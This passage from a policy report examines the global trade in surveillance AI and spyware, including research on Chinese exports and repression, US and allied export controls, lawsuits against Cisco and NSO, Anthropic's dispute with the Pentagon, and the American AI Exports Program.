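American sales leaned clearly towards mature democracies until 2017, but not over the whole period. American firms must therefore have reached proportionally more new customers among autocracies and weak democracies from 2018 onwards. The measure counts only whether a country has bought anything, so part of the reason may be that these firms had already sold to most of the rich democracies. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (Microsoft, Google and IBM) adopted limits on selling surveillance AI from 2018, so the lean towards democracies was strongest before any company had a formal policy.

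### Why China leads in this technology

Beraja and colleagues trace much of China's strength to its own government's demand. In earlier research on Chinese facial recognition companies, they found that local police bought AI partly to suppress unrest. A company that won a police contract got both money and access to government data, such as video from street cameras, which it could use to train its software. Companies with these contracts developed more new products and became more likely to export.

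Economists call this a home-market effect. Firms that serve a large demand at home get better at making the product and can then sell it abroad. Here the demand came from a Chinese state that wanted to watch its population, so the products suit other governments that want the same thing. Leadership is linked to repression more directly here than in most of AI, because surveillance helped to build China's lead.

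The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Chinese AI firms also received generous subsidies, and the economists could not test whether Beijing subsidises sales to autocracies in particular. The United States became the second-strongest exporter without anything like China's domestic surveillance, so exporters must have other ways to succeed in this market.

### Whether the imports cause repression

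Beraja and colleagues accept that when a country imports surveillance AI and its elections get worse, the imports may not be the cause. They suggest that both may result from a government's move towards tighter control. For example, a president who faces mass protests and decides to stay in power at any cost might buy cameras, jail his rivals and close newspapers. The elections might have got just as bad without the cameras.

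Some of their other results are also reasons for caution. When they counted only smart-city deals, in which the buyer is clearly a government, the decline in election quality shrank from 0.56 to 0.21 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. If police use of cameras caused the decline, the effect should have been at least as clear in these deals. Of the 21 countries that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. That difference could easily be due to chance.

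To test whether the technology affects repression, researchers would need to find governments that got it for reasons unrelated to their plans for repression, perhaps because a foreign lender happened to offer financing that year. They could then compare these governments with similar ones that did not get it. They would also need a measure of repression that does not depend on who sold the equipment. To judge the claim about leadership, they would also have to compare Chinese systems with similar systems from other countries.

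Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closest to such a test. They studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received Huawei technology, they estimated how experts would have rated its digital repression without it. They based the estimate on countries that had received none and fitted it to the recipient's own record over at least five earlier years. They then compared the estimates with the experts' actual ratings.

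In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring each increased after Huawei's projects, by 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 percent of that gap. The effects took a year or two to appear and then mostly lasted. There was no consistent effect in democracies.

The two researchers also checked some rival explanations and found that neither the general growth of internet access nor Chinese aid or weapons increased digital repression. The result for aid and weapons suggests that the experts were not just giving worse ratings to countries close to Beijing.

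This is good evidence that imported technology can make an autocracy more repressive, and it is much stronger than a correlation between purchases and bad elections. But a projection from past trends cannot detect a decision to crack down that a ruler makes in the same year he signs the contract. About 90 percent of the money also went to communications equipment, so the results apply more to phone and internet networks than to facial recognition. And the comparison was with internet growth in general, not with networks that European or American companies had built, which an autocrat might have used in the same way.

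Democracies' own institutions seem to provide some protection. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei technology in the data. After its president quietly set up a unit to collect confidential personal data, prosecutors raided his offices in 2020 and he had to close the unit. Weaker democracies are less safe. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Zambia and in more authoritarian Uganda spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

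*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis that used data on protests and trade, argues that scholars have substantially overstated how much repression China exports.

### Why governments buy Chinese systems

American politicians tend to describe the trade as something Beijing does to other countries. In 2019 Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, warned that exports of Chinese technology gave countries the tools to copy Beijing's model of control. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem The Global Spread Of Its Tools* (2022) accepts that buyers have their own aims but argues that Beijing's promotion of the technology shapes what poorer countries adopt. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that demand depends more on local politics than on Chinese grand strategy.

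Greitens found support for both accounts in her 2020 data. Countries that mattered strategically to China were more likely to adopt its platforms, and so were countries with high crime rates. A country's level of democracy made little difference. Adopters included France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia.

This does not necessarily contradict Beraja and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Greitens looked at which countries had a Chinese platform, while Beraja and colleagues compared China's surveillance sales with its other exports, which go to every kind of government. The absolute gap is not very big, at 1.6 Chinese deals per mature democracy and 2.2 per autocracy or weak democracy. Carter and Carter also found, after accounting for other differences, that autocracies were no more likely to get Huawei technology. The typical recipient was a populous,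 poor country that already received Chinese aid.

The Philippines' deal for Chinese surveillance cameras combined a local demand for better policing with Chinese financing. During Xi Jinping's visit in November 2018, the Philippine government agreed to a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and a Chinese construction company, aiming to cut crime by 15 percent and improve police response times by 25 percent. A Chinese state bank was to lend 94 percent of the nearly $400 million cost. Philippine legislators objected that the equipment might expose citizens' data, and the interior secretary promised that only Filipinos would manage it. The American company IBM already had smart-city projects in three Philippine cities, so Chinese companies were not the country's only source of surveillance technology.

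Greitens has since put more weight on a country's relations with Beijing. In *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, Greitens (2025) told a US congressional commission about a working paper with Edward Goldring. They found that the existence and closeness of a country's strategic partnership with China best predict whether it receives Chinese surveillance technology. This does not show which government takes the initiative, because a ruler who wants help staying in power has good reason to seek a partnership.

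She described two kinds of buyers. Authoritarian leaders want help keeping power, and many of them share Beijing's fear of popular uprisings. Other governments sincerely want to reduce violent crime. China often offers them affordable help quickly, while American help tends to be slow and piecemeal. A warning from Washington about digital authoritarianism is unlikely to persuade a mayor who was elected to reduce the murder rate.

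The equipment also comes with a relationship between police forces, and a better American chatbot is no substitute for either. In 2024 China offered to train 3,000 foreign police officers over the following year. The Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), by Greitens and two co-authors, examines such help alongside the technology. A June 2026 paper she co-wrote counted at least 205 Chinese police and security agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006.

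### Frontier models and surveillance tools

Police forces have been buying facial recognition systems, which compare camera images with stored photographs. Chinese companies were selling these systems around the world years before ChatGPT appeared. A city that wants one needs cameras, a network, storage, people to install and maintain it, and often a loan. It does not need the best general-purpose AI model, or even a very good one. People who say that American leadership will hold back digital authoritarianism usually have frontier models in mind, which are a different product.

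Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank, called China arguably the leading exporter of complete AI surveillance systems. According to China Observers, a research platform, China supplied 51 percent of Africa's surveillance technology imports in 2023 and 49 percent of those of South-West Asia and North Africa. The EU supplied 22 and 18 percent respectively, and the United States 3 to 5 percent, although US laboratories had the best frontier models that year.

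That gap may narrow as general-purpose models become useful for surveillance. A model that can read millions of intercepted messages, or search hours of video for a person who fits a written description, could do work that used to take a large secret police force. American companies can refuse to do this work for a repressive government, but the government can use a Chinese open-weight model instead. The current American lead would delay this kind of surveillance by about three months.

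A lead in surveillance tools themselves would give Washington more influence, but only if it was willing to turn customers away. American companies already rank second in this market, and they too have sold to autocracies and weak democracies. Companies in democracies also sell spyware, which breaks into phones. Washington has put sanctions on the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, but its power to do so does not come from having the best language models. Fewer governments would have these tools only if American companies won the camera contracts and then refused the worst customers, or if Washington persuaded the other countries that sell the tools to refuse those customers as well.

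## Restricting the sale of surveillance and spyware tools

The United States has four main ways to try to keep surveillance tools from repressive governments. It can require its own companies to get a licence before they export, deny American parts and software to foreign sellers, impose sanctions on sellers, and agree on common rules with its allies.

Allies gain most directly from limits on spyware, which lets its operator break into a phone and read its messages. A government can use spyware against people in other countries, whereas a facial recognition system watches people in the city that bought it. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, has found 48 governments that target exiles abroad, and counts at least 19 of them as users of commercial spyware. British officials and members of the European Parliament have also been victims of spyware. In April 2026 Britain's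 National Cyber Security Centre estimated that about 100 countries had spyware or similar tools that they could use against British devices, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

### Controls on Chinese camera and AI companies

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American goods, software or technology without a licence. In October 2019 the department added 28 Chinese organisations through a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*. Most were police bodies in Xinjiang, the region where China detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The rest were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, as Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights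 Abuses in Xinjiang* reported.

A company on the list can still sell its own products to anyone. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said the aim was to ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations". That is narrower than stopping Hikvision from equipping police forces in Africa or Latin America, which the listing could do only indirectly, by making Hikvision's cameras worse or more expensive.

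The listing did end some valuable partnerships. The American chipmakers Nvidia and Intel stopped helping China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras when Washington imposed sanctions, according to a 2025 Associated Press investigation. But in 2022 Nvidia advertised that two other Chinese surveillance companies were using its chips, one of them to identify people by how they walk. Nvidia says those relationships have ended. In 2024 the American company Western Digital was still promoting its partnership with the camera maker Uniview, months before Washington sanctioned Uniview too.

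Hikvision's revenue grew by about 60 percent, from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 92 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. It might have grown faster without the listing, and the totals include products unrelated to policing. SenseTime raised more than $700 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in December 2021, although the US government had just barred Americans from investing in it. China supplied about half of Africa's surveillance technology imports in 2023, four years after the listings. The controls may have cost these companies money and limited their access to good chips, but they did not push Chinese suppliers out of the market.

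Washington has since loosened its controls on some of the best components. *Commerce greenlit over 800,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China* (Carter, 2026) describes documents showing that the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to Chinese buyers. A surveillance company on the Entity List would still need its own licence to buy such chips. But it could rent time on them from a Chinese cloud company that owns them, and this would be harder for American officials to trace than a shipment.

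### Common rules with allies

American controls work better if other sellers adopt them. The trade newsletter WTTL reported that in March 2023 the United States and 23 other countries agreed to use their export controls against goods and software that enable human rights abuses. This agreement, the code of conduct of the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, is not binding. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023) explains that the United States also changed its own regulations to make protecting human rights anywhere in the world an explicit ground for putting a company on the Entity List. The founding members included Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not Israel or Italy, which both have spyware companies.

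The European Union's dual-use regulation, a binding law that has applied since September 2021, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. European companies need a licence to export the surveillance products on the EU's list, including some equipment for intercepting calls and breaking into devices. They also need one for an unlisted surveillance product if their government tells them the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A company that discovers such a risk itself has to report it.

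National governments decide whether to grant export licences, so each government determines how strictly the law applies. In December 2022 the New York Times reported, and the Greek government confirmed, that Greece had licensed the export of the spyware Predator to Madagascar, a country with a history of repression.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal specifically with commercial hacking tools. Twenty-seven countries have signed its voluntary code for governments, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). On 11 November 2026, 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed a second set of guidelines for the companies that make, sell or finance the tools. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that companies are supposed to vet their customers and stop sales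 and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Companies that don't do this face no penalty. About two-thirds of the 43 countries represented at the conference did not endorse the guidelines.

Access Now, a digital rights group, had wanted every tool to have a compulsory "kill switch" so that the seller could disable it, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). Starks also quotes Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who says that governments have no clear way to report what they have done under the code or to track one another. An ally that refuses a sale therefore cannot tell whether the others are refusing too.

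Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, notes that Israel, India and Spain were still outside the process in July. He also quotes Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights investigator, who thinks the process makes spyware respectable, because a code for responsible use assumes that governments will keep using it. Supporters answer that a small group can agree on more than a large one, and that drafting the code led some governments to debate the subject for the first time.

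So far there is little sign that the code has changed what governments do. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that any signatory had changed its behaviour. The guidelines for companies are too new to judge. They are most likely to succeed through governments that buy spyware or license its export, because these governments can refuse companies that break the rules. Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains how licensing officials can do this under existing laws.

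| Instrument | What it restricts | Status in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Supplying American technology to named organisations | In force; includes the spyware maker NSO Group since 2021 | Yes |
| Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative | Exports that could enable abuses | Code agreed by 24 countries in 2023 | No |
| US order on commercial spyware (2023) | Use by American federal agencies | In force | Yes, but each agency judges the risk |
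| EU dual-use regulation | Exports from EU countries | In force since 2021 | Yes, through national licences |
| Pall Mall code for governments | Governments' purchases, use and exports | 27 signatories | No |
| Pall Mall guidelines for companies | Companies that make, sell or finance hacking tools | Endorsed by 14 governments in November 2026 | No |

### What happens when a buyer switches

A refusal to sell keeps a tool from a government only if the government cannot get a similar one elsewhere. Suppose the leader's companies account for 30 percent of all sales to repressive governments and refuse all of these customers. If 80 percent of the refused customers switch to another seller, total sales fall by 20 percent of 30 percent, or 6 percent. In general, the fall in sales is the refusing companies' share of the market multiplied by the share of refused customers who do not switch.

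The real American share is smaller than in this example. Of the sales of surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies that Beraja and colleagues recorded between 2008 and 2021, American companies made 9 percent, Chinese companies made 26 percent, and companies from other countries made the rest.

| Who refuses | Share of sales | Fall in sales if 80% switch | Fall in sales if 50% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
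| American companies, in the example | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| American companies, in the recorded deals | 9% | 2% | 5% |
| All companies outside China | 74% | 15% | 37% |

These shares are based on the number of deals, not their value, and many of the governments in the group are flawed democracies that nobody proposes to cut off. The American figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on what the United States could achieve alone. In Africa, American companies supplied at most 5 percent of surveillance imports in 2023, so a complete American ban would reduce sales by 1 percent or less if 80 percent of the buyers switched to other suppliers.

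The switching rate is much harder to measure, because a list of completed sales does not show which buyers another company had turned away. The rate is probably high for cameras and facial recognition, since companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI in that period. A refused buyer may still have to wait longer, pay more or accept a worse system, and the calculation leaves out these effects. An agreement among many sellers covers more of the market and leaves refused buyers with fewer alternatives. But one large seller outside the agreement can undo much of this benefit, as with any weakest-link good.

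A company's refusal to sell surveillance tools can come too late, as IBM's experience in Xinjiang shows. According to leaked emails obtained by AP, IBM's agents in China sold a program called i2 to police units, including Xinjiang's, through the 2010s. Police use i2 to analyse connections between people. One former agent, a Chinese company called Landasoft, copied the software and used it to build a system that labelled hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. IBM says its records show no sale of i2 to Xinjiang's police. It also says that it broke with Landasoft in 2014 and banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet in 2015, but by then Landasoft no longer needed IBM.

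Washington has more leverage over spyware than over cameras. Apple and Google, two American companies, make the software on most of the world's phones, so they can fix the flaws that spyware exploits. If an AI model finds a flaw first and the maker fixes it, no spyware company can use it against an updated phone in any country. This is one of the few ways a lead in frontier AI could directly restrict a tool of repression, but its effect is limited because spyware companies can also use capable models to look for flaws.

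The American market is also valuable to spyware companies. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, has spent close to $8 million on lobbying in Washington since 2020, Michigan Public reports, and getting off the Entity List is thought to be its main goal. That spending suggests the restriction hurts the company.

### Democracies sell these tools too

All of these measures depend on the leading country and its allies wanting to restrict the trade. Critics argue that democracies have been some of the most important suppliers of these tools, so a lead for democratic companies may only change whose tools a repressive government uses. The history of China's own surveillance system is the best evidence for this objection.

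AP concluded that American companies had largely designed and built that system. Its reporters drew on a huge leak of emails and databases from one Chinese surveillance company, thousands of procurement records, and interviews with more than 100 engineers, executives, officials and others. They found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies, despite repeated warnings about abuses. German, Japanese and South Korean companies had smaller roles.

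Some of the sales gave Chinese police tools closely tied to repression. In 2009 IBM, Oracle and the mapping company Esri sold software for a national police mapping system. Systems of this kind still alert the police when Uyghurs, Tibetans or dissidents leave a province or even a village. Esri denies involvement. Dell and VMware, which Dell then owned, sold cloud software and storage to police, or to organisations that supplied police with data, in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022. In 2019 Dell advertised a laptop for Chinese police with "all-race recognition", which it had developed with Yitu. Dell says it carefully checks its compliance with export controls.

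Other items on AP's list, such as walkie-talkies, memory cards and laboratory pipettes, are ordinary goods that police could easily have bought from someone else. Some of the evidence comes from advertising, in which companies tend to exaggerate. These weaknesses make it hard to say how much of China's system depended on American suppliers, but they do not affect the cases backed by leaked emails and contracts.

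For more than a decade, the US Commercial Service, part of the Commerce Department, matched American companies with Chinese police and security buyers, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Another part of the department runs the Entity List. The US government restricted exports of mapping software to China in 2020, but AP describes those restrictions as narrow.

If Beraja and colleagues are right that Chinese companies became strong exporters because they first served their own police, the American companies that equipped those police helped create the competitors that Washington now wants allies to avoid. The United States led in most of the technology involved during those years, but its lead did not limit digital authoritarianism.

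### Spyware from Israel, Europe and the United States

Countries other than China also produce commercial spyware. The three companies behind the best-known products, NSO Group, Intellexa and Paragon Solutions, all began in Israel, an American partner, and parts of the industry are based in Italy, Luxembourg and Ireland. Between June 2020 and November 2021, unidentified attackers used NSO's Pegasus at least 226 times against the staff of El Faro, an independent Salvadoran news outlet, and the attacks became more frequent just before it published major investigations. In 2025 the American-owned messaging service WhatsApp found that Paragon's Graphite had targeted more than 90 of its users. Researchers confirmed that the targets included journalists and activists in Italy, a member of both the EU and NATO.

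For several years the United States led the effort against this trade. The Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List in 2021, and in 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people connected with Intellexa, which makes Predator. President Biden's executive order of March 2023 prohibits federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens American security or that foreign governments could misuse. The order has large exceptions. Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games*, a law firm's summary, points out that it does not cover purchases by state and local police or spyware that the government makes itself. An agency may also buy commercial spyware if it decides for itself that the risk is not significant.

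The Trump administration has kept the order but has been friendlier to the spyware industry. In 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that deports people, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon. The Biden administration suspended it within about a week of the news to check whether it complied with the order, according to Access Now. The Trump administration lifted the suspension in August 2025, after an American investment firm had bought Paragon. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the sale let ICE get around a ban aimed at foreign-controlled spyware. But American ownership does not settle whether the contract complies, because the order also covers misuse, and Paragon's Graphite spyware had already been found on Italian journalists' phones.

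ICE closed the contract in January 2026. In April its acting director wrote to members of Congress that he had approved the use of spyware against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers, and that the agency complied with the order. He did not name the product, although Access Now says ICE has told Congress that it used Paragon's tools in drug cases. In May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no current contract or relationship with Paragon, according to WHQR (2026), an American public radio station. ICE may have stopped using spyware or may be using another company's.

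In December 2025 the Treasury also lifted its sanctions on three senior people connected with Intellexa. Two months later a Greek court convicted one of them over Predator abuses in Greece. NSO announced that American investors had bought it and named David Friedman, Trump's first-term ambassador to Israel, as its chairman. The company is still on the Entity List, but it told an American court that US agencies could reasonably be expected to use Pegasus. Steven Feldstein, who compiled the first count of AI surveillance buyers, told Michigan Public that the American stand against the industry was starting to erode.

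A leading country that buys spyware for its own police can still bar companies from selling it to dictators. Its purchases make that harder, because they fund the companies' research and let other governments point to them when it objects to what those governments buy. Britain and France face the same problem. Participants in the Pall Mall Process have complained that both countries were trying to restrict other states' access to these tools while promoting their own spyware industries.

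### Exposure and lawsuits

Defenders of democratic suppliers reply that open societies expose and punish abuses, while authoritarian ones cover them up. A Chinese news agency could hardly have published an investigation of Hikvision similar to the one by AP, an American organisation. Exposure has had some effect. Several companies told AP's reporters that the relationships they asked about were over. Thermo Fisher, a biotechnology company, stopped selling DNA kits in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024, although it still promotes them to police elsewhere in China. But much of AP's evidence concerned sales from ten or fifteen years earlier, so exposure often came long after the police had the equipment.

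Courts have not always held sellers of surveillance tools liable. In 2011 followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sued the American network company Cisco. They said it had customised a surveillance system called Golden Shield in its California offices, and that Chinese officials had used the system to find, arrest and torture them. On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against them without deciding whether their allegations about Cisco were true.

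The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law, and on a 1991 law that allows suits over torture. According to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, the court held that neither law lets victims sue somebody for helping a government commit abuses. It also limited the older law to three offences recognised in the eighteenth century, including piracy. Victims rarely won these cases in court, but companies sometimes paid to settle them. White & Case expects the ruling to lead to fewer large settlements.

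In *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling*, Scheffer argues that the decision effectively cleared the way for American companies to help repressive governments. He was the first American ambassador for war crimes issues and joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. His conclusion goes somewhat too far, since export controls still apply and, as he says, victims can try state and foreign courts. Still, the ruling, which took 15 years, removed the main federal route for suing an American seller of surveillance technology.

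Suits against spyware makers have gone a little better, mostly when an American company brought them. WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on 1,400 of its users in 2019. In October 2025 a federal judge ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp but cut the punitive damages from $167 million to about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO has appealed.

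WhatsApp later told the court that NSO was breaking the order, citing 23 new accounts that showed signs of NSO's testing. On 16 October 2026 the judge found the evidence insufficient. According to Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, WhatsApp had withheld details of how it detected the accounts because spyware makers could use them to hide better. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Companies that can detect spyware therefore have to choose between proving their case in court and keeping their detection methods secret.

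Individual victims abroad have had less success. On 30 September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed the El Faro journalists' suit against NSO because they had not shown that the case belonged there (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). The journalists had argued that the attacks used infrastructure in the state. Their lawyers plan to appeal (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*).

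| Case | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Falun Gong followers against Cisco | Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that they could not sue for aiding abuses |
| WhatsApp against NSO | Won an injunction and about $4 million; lost a later attempt to enforce the injunction |
| Apple against NSO | Apple dropped the suit in 2024 |
| El Faro staff against NSO | Dismissed in September 2026; appeal planned |
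| Greek prosecution over Predator | Conviction in February 2026 |

Open societies hold sellers accountable more than China does, and the WhatsApp injunction and the Greek conviction are examples. But victims have seldom obtained anything from American courts, and an ally's citizens may do better in their own courts.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Advocates of a democratic lead also say that democracies will not turn AI on their own people. Amodei made this a condition of membership in his proposed coalition. His company, Anthropic, then fell out with the American government after seeking assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government had refused to accept any restrictions and that the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for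 suppliers whose products could let an adversary sabotage or spy on American systems.

American courts have disagreed about the label. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

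The government has a reasonable concern. An army does not want to discover during an operation that a supplier objects to how it is using the product, and in a democracy elected officials and the law should set the limits on surveillance. The Pentagon's refusal to accept a contractual ban is not evidence that it planned mass surveillance.

Anthropic argues that Washington punished it for stating its conditions. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can ordinarily go to another supplier, and the Pentagon had other American laboratories available. It went further by applying the label, which gave every other AI company a reason to hesitate before asking for similar limits. That weakens one of the safeguards advocates count on, the ability of companies in democracies to refuse to help with repression.

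Supporters of American leadership can point out that Anthropic sued its own government and won in one court, which a Chinese company in a dispute with the Chinese military could not expect to do. How much protection this difference gives will depend partly on whether the full appeals court agrees to hear the case and what it decides.

Allies have a further reason for concern, because the assurance Anthropic wanted was about the surveillance of Americans. Even if the Pentagon had agreed, it would not have covered people in Germany or Japan, and American law already gives foreigners abroad much less protection from surveillance than it gives citizens. An allied government that wanted a similar promise for its own people would have to seek it from a US government that has just refused to make one about Americans.

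## Competing offers to other countries: American AI packages and Chinese open models

Many advocates of American leadership would rather compete for foreign governments' business than refuse to sell to them, because a government that one seller turns away can usually find another. They argue that a country whose ministries, hospitals and data centres run on American AI will buy less from China and will adopt American rules along with the products. William Kimmitt, the US under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in an International Trade Administration announcement that he wanted the world's next AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values".

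American AI packages can limit digital authoritarianism only if a country can get them, it chooses them over the Chinese alternative, and that choice changes how its government treats people. The US government has put most of its effort into making these packages available.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), aims to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from adversaries. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* says the exports will also strengthen ties with allies. The government can support the sales with loans, loan guarantees, investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

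Groups of companies compete to sell "full-stack" packages, which cover everything a buyer needs to use AI. For example, a health-software firm might join a chipmaker, a cloud provider and an AI laboratory to sell a hospital network the servers and a program that drafts doctors' notes. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (April 2026) sets out the detailed rules.

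| Layer of the package | What it contains | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | Mainly American companies; a foreign company may lead in its home country, by exception |
| Data | Pipelines and labelling | Any company without Chinese or other adversary control |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owners at least 51 percent American, with exceptions for some open-weight models and for a foreign company in its home country |
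| Security | Protection for models and systems | Same as for data |
| Applications | Programs for health, farming, defence, government and other uses | Same as for data |

Officials presume that a package has enough American content if manufacturing in the United States accounts for at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, but they can approve a package below that threshold or reject one that meets it. They may need to approve some packages below the threshold because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design.

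The rules' exception for foreign companies applies to "National Champion Enterprises". *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of Mistral, France's leading AI developer. Mistral could supply the model in a package for France if American companies supplied most of the rest, but it could not be the champion in a package for Germany or Kenya. An ally's AI company can therefore use the programme to defend its home market, but not to export its models on equal terms with American companies.

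No package may include an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, even if an American company would run it.

The programme's rollout had been late and sometimes confused, Axios reported in March in *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said this was three times what the department had expected, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But former officials told Politico that it was far fewer than expected, according to GPPi.

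On 16 November the department named the first 33 packages, about two in five of the applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes how American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu". The department has also replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term. Companies with packages on the menu get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal financing, but neither the licences nor the financing is guaranteed.

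The figures of 78 and 33 don't measure demand abroad, because a group of companies could apply without naming a buyer. Perhaps recognising this, the department opened a second phase on 30 November in which companies can apply for individual deals without offering the full stack. This suits a ministry that already has a data centre and only wants a better model.

Some of the programme's eventual sales would have happened without it. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that industry would pursue regardless. GPPi similarly notes that AI companies' existing sales channels abroad seem to work well. The programme would do more to displace Chinese suppliers if it paid for projects that American companies find unprofitable, such as a data centre in a poor country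 with unreliable electricity.

### An offer that needs a licence

On the day the Commerce Department announced its 33 packages, it also filed a rule that makes American chips harder to get in five countries. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Officials believe chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with buyers in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

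In August, GPPi named Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya as examples of the contested markets where the export programme would probably concentrate. Three months later, two of those countries needed licences.

The rule exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor needs one. This makes some sense as a guard against smuggling, since American officials can supervise American owners more easily. It also means that Brazil can get the American offer most easily when American companies own the hardware.

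### What buyers have to promise

Neither Trump's order nor the April rules attach any condition of their own on human rights or surveillance. Applicants have to describe how they will protect privacy and secure the system, and to follow American export-control law. That law lets officials refuse a licence or blacklist a customer over abuses, a power they had before the programme existed. *Promoting the Stack*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, quotes the administration's promise that deals will meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". A secret police force could comply with all of these standards, which are meant to keep hackers and Chinese buyers out.

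The April rules also widened the range of products. The 2025 order's examples of applications included education, healthcare and farming, and the new rules add defence and government administration. Companies may apply before they know who the end users will be, so officials can accept a package without knowing whether a health ministry or an interior ministry will buy it.

The department could easily require buyers to promise not to use a package to identify protesters or track political opponents, and make continued service depend on keeping that promise. The promise would be easiest to enforce where an American company runs the system, and much harder where the buyer has its own chips and its own copy of the model.

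### The Gulf data centres

The Gulf monarchies have bought more American AI hardware than most allies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes the latest agreement. On 23 November the department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies will run in Qatar.

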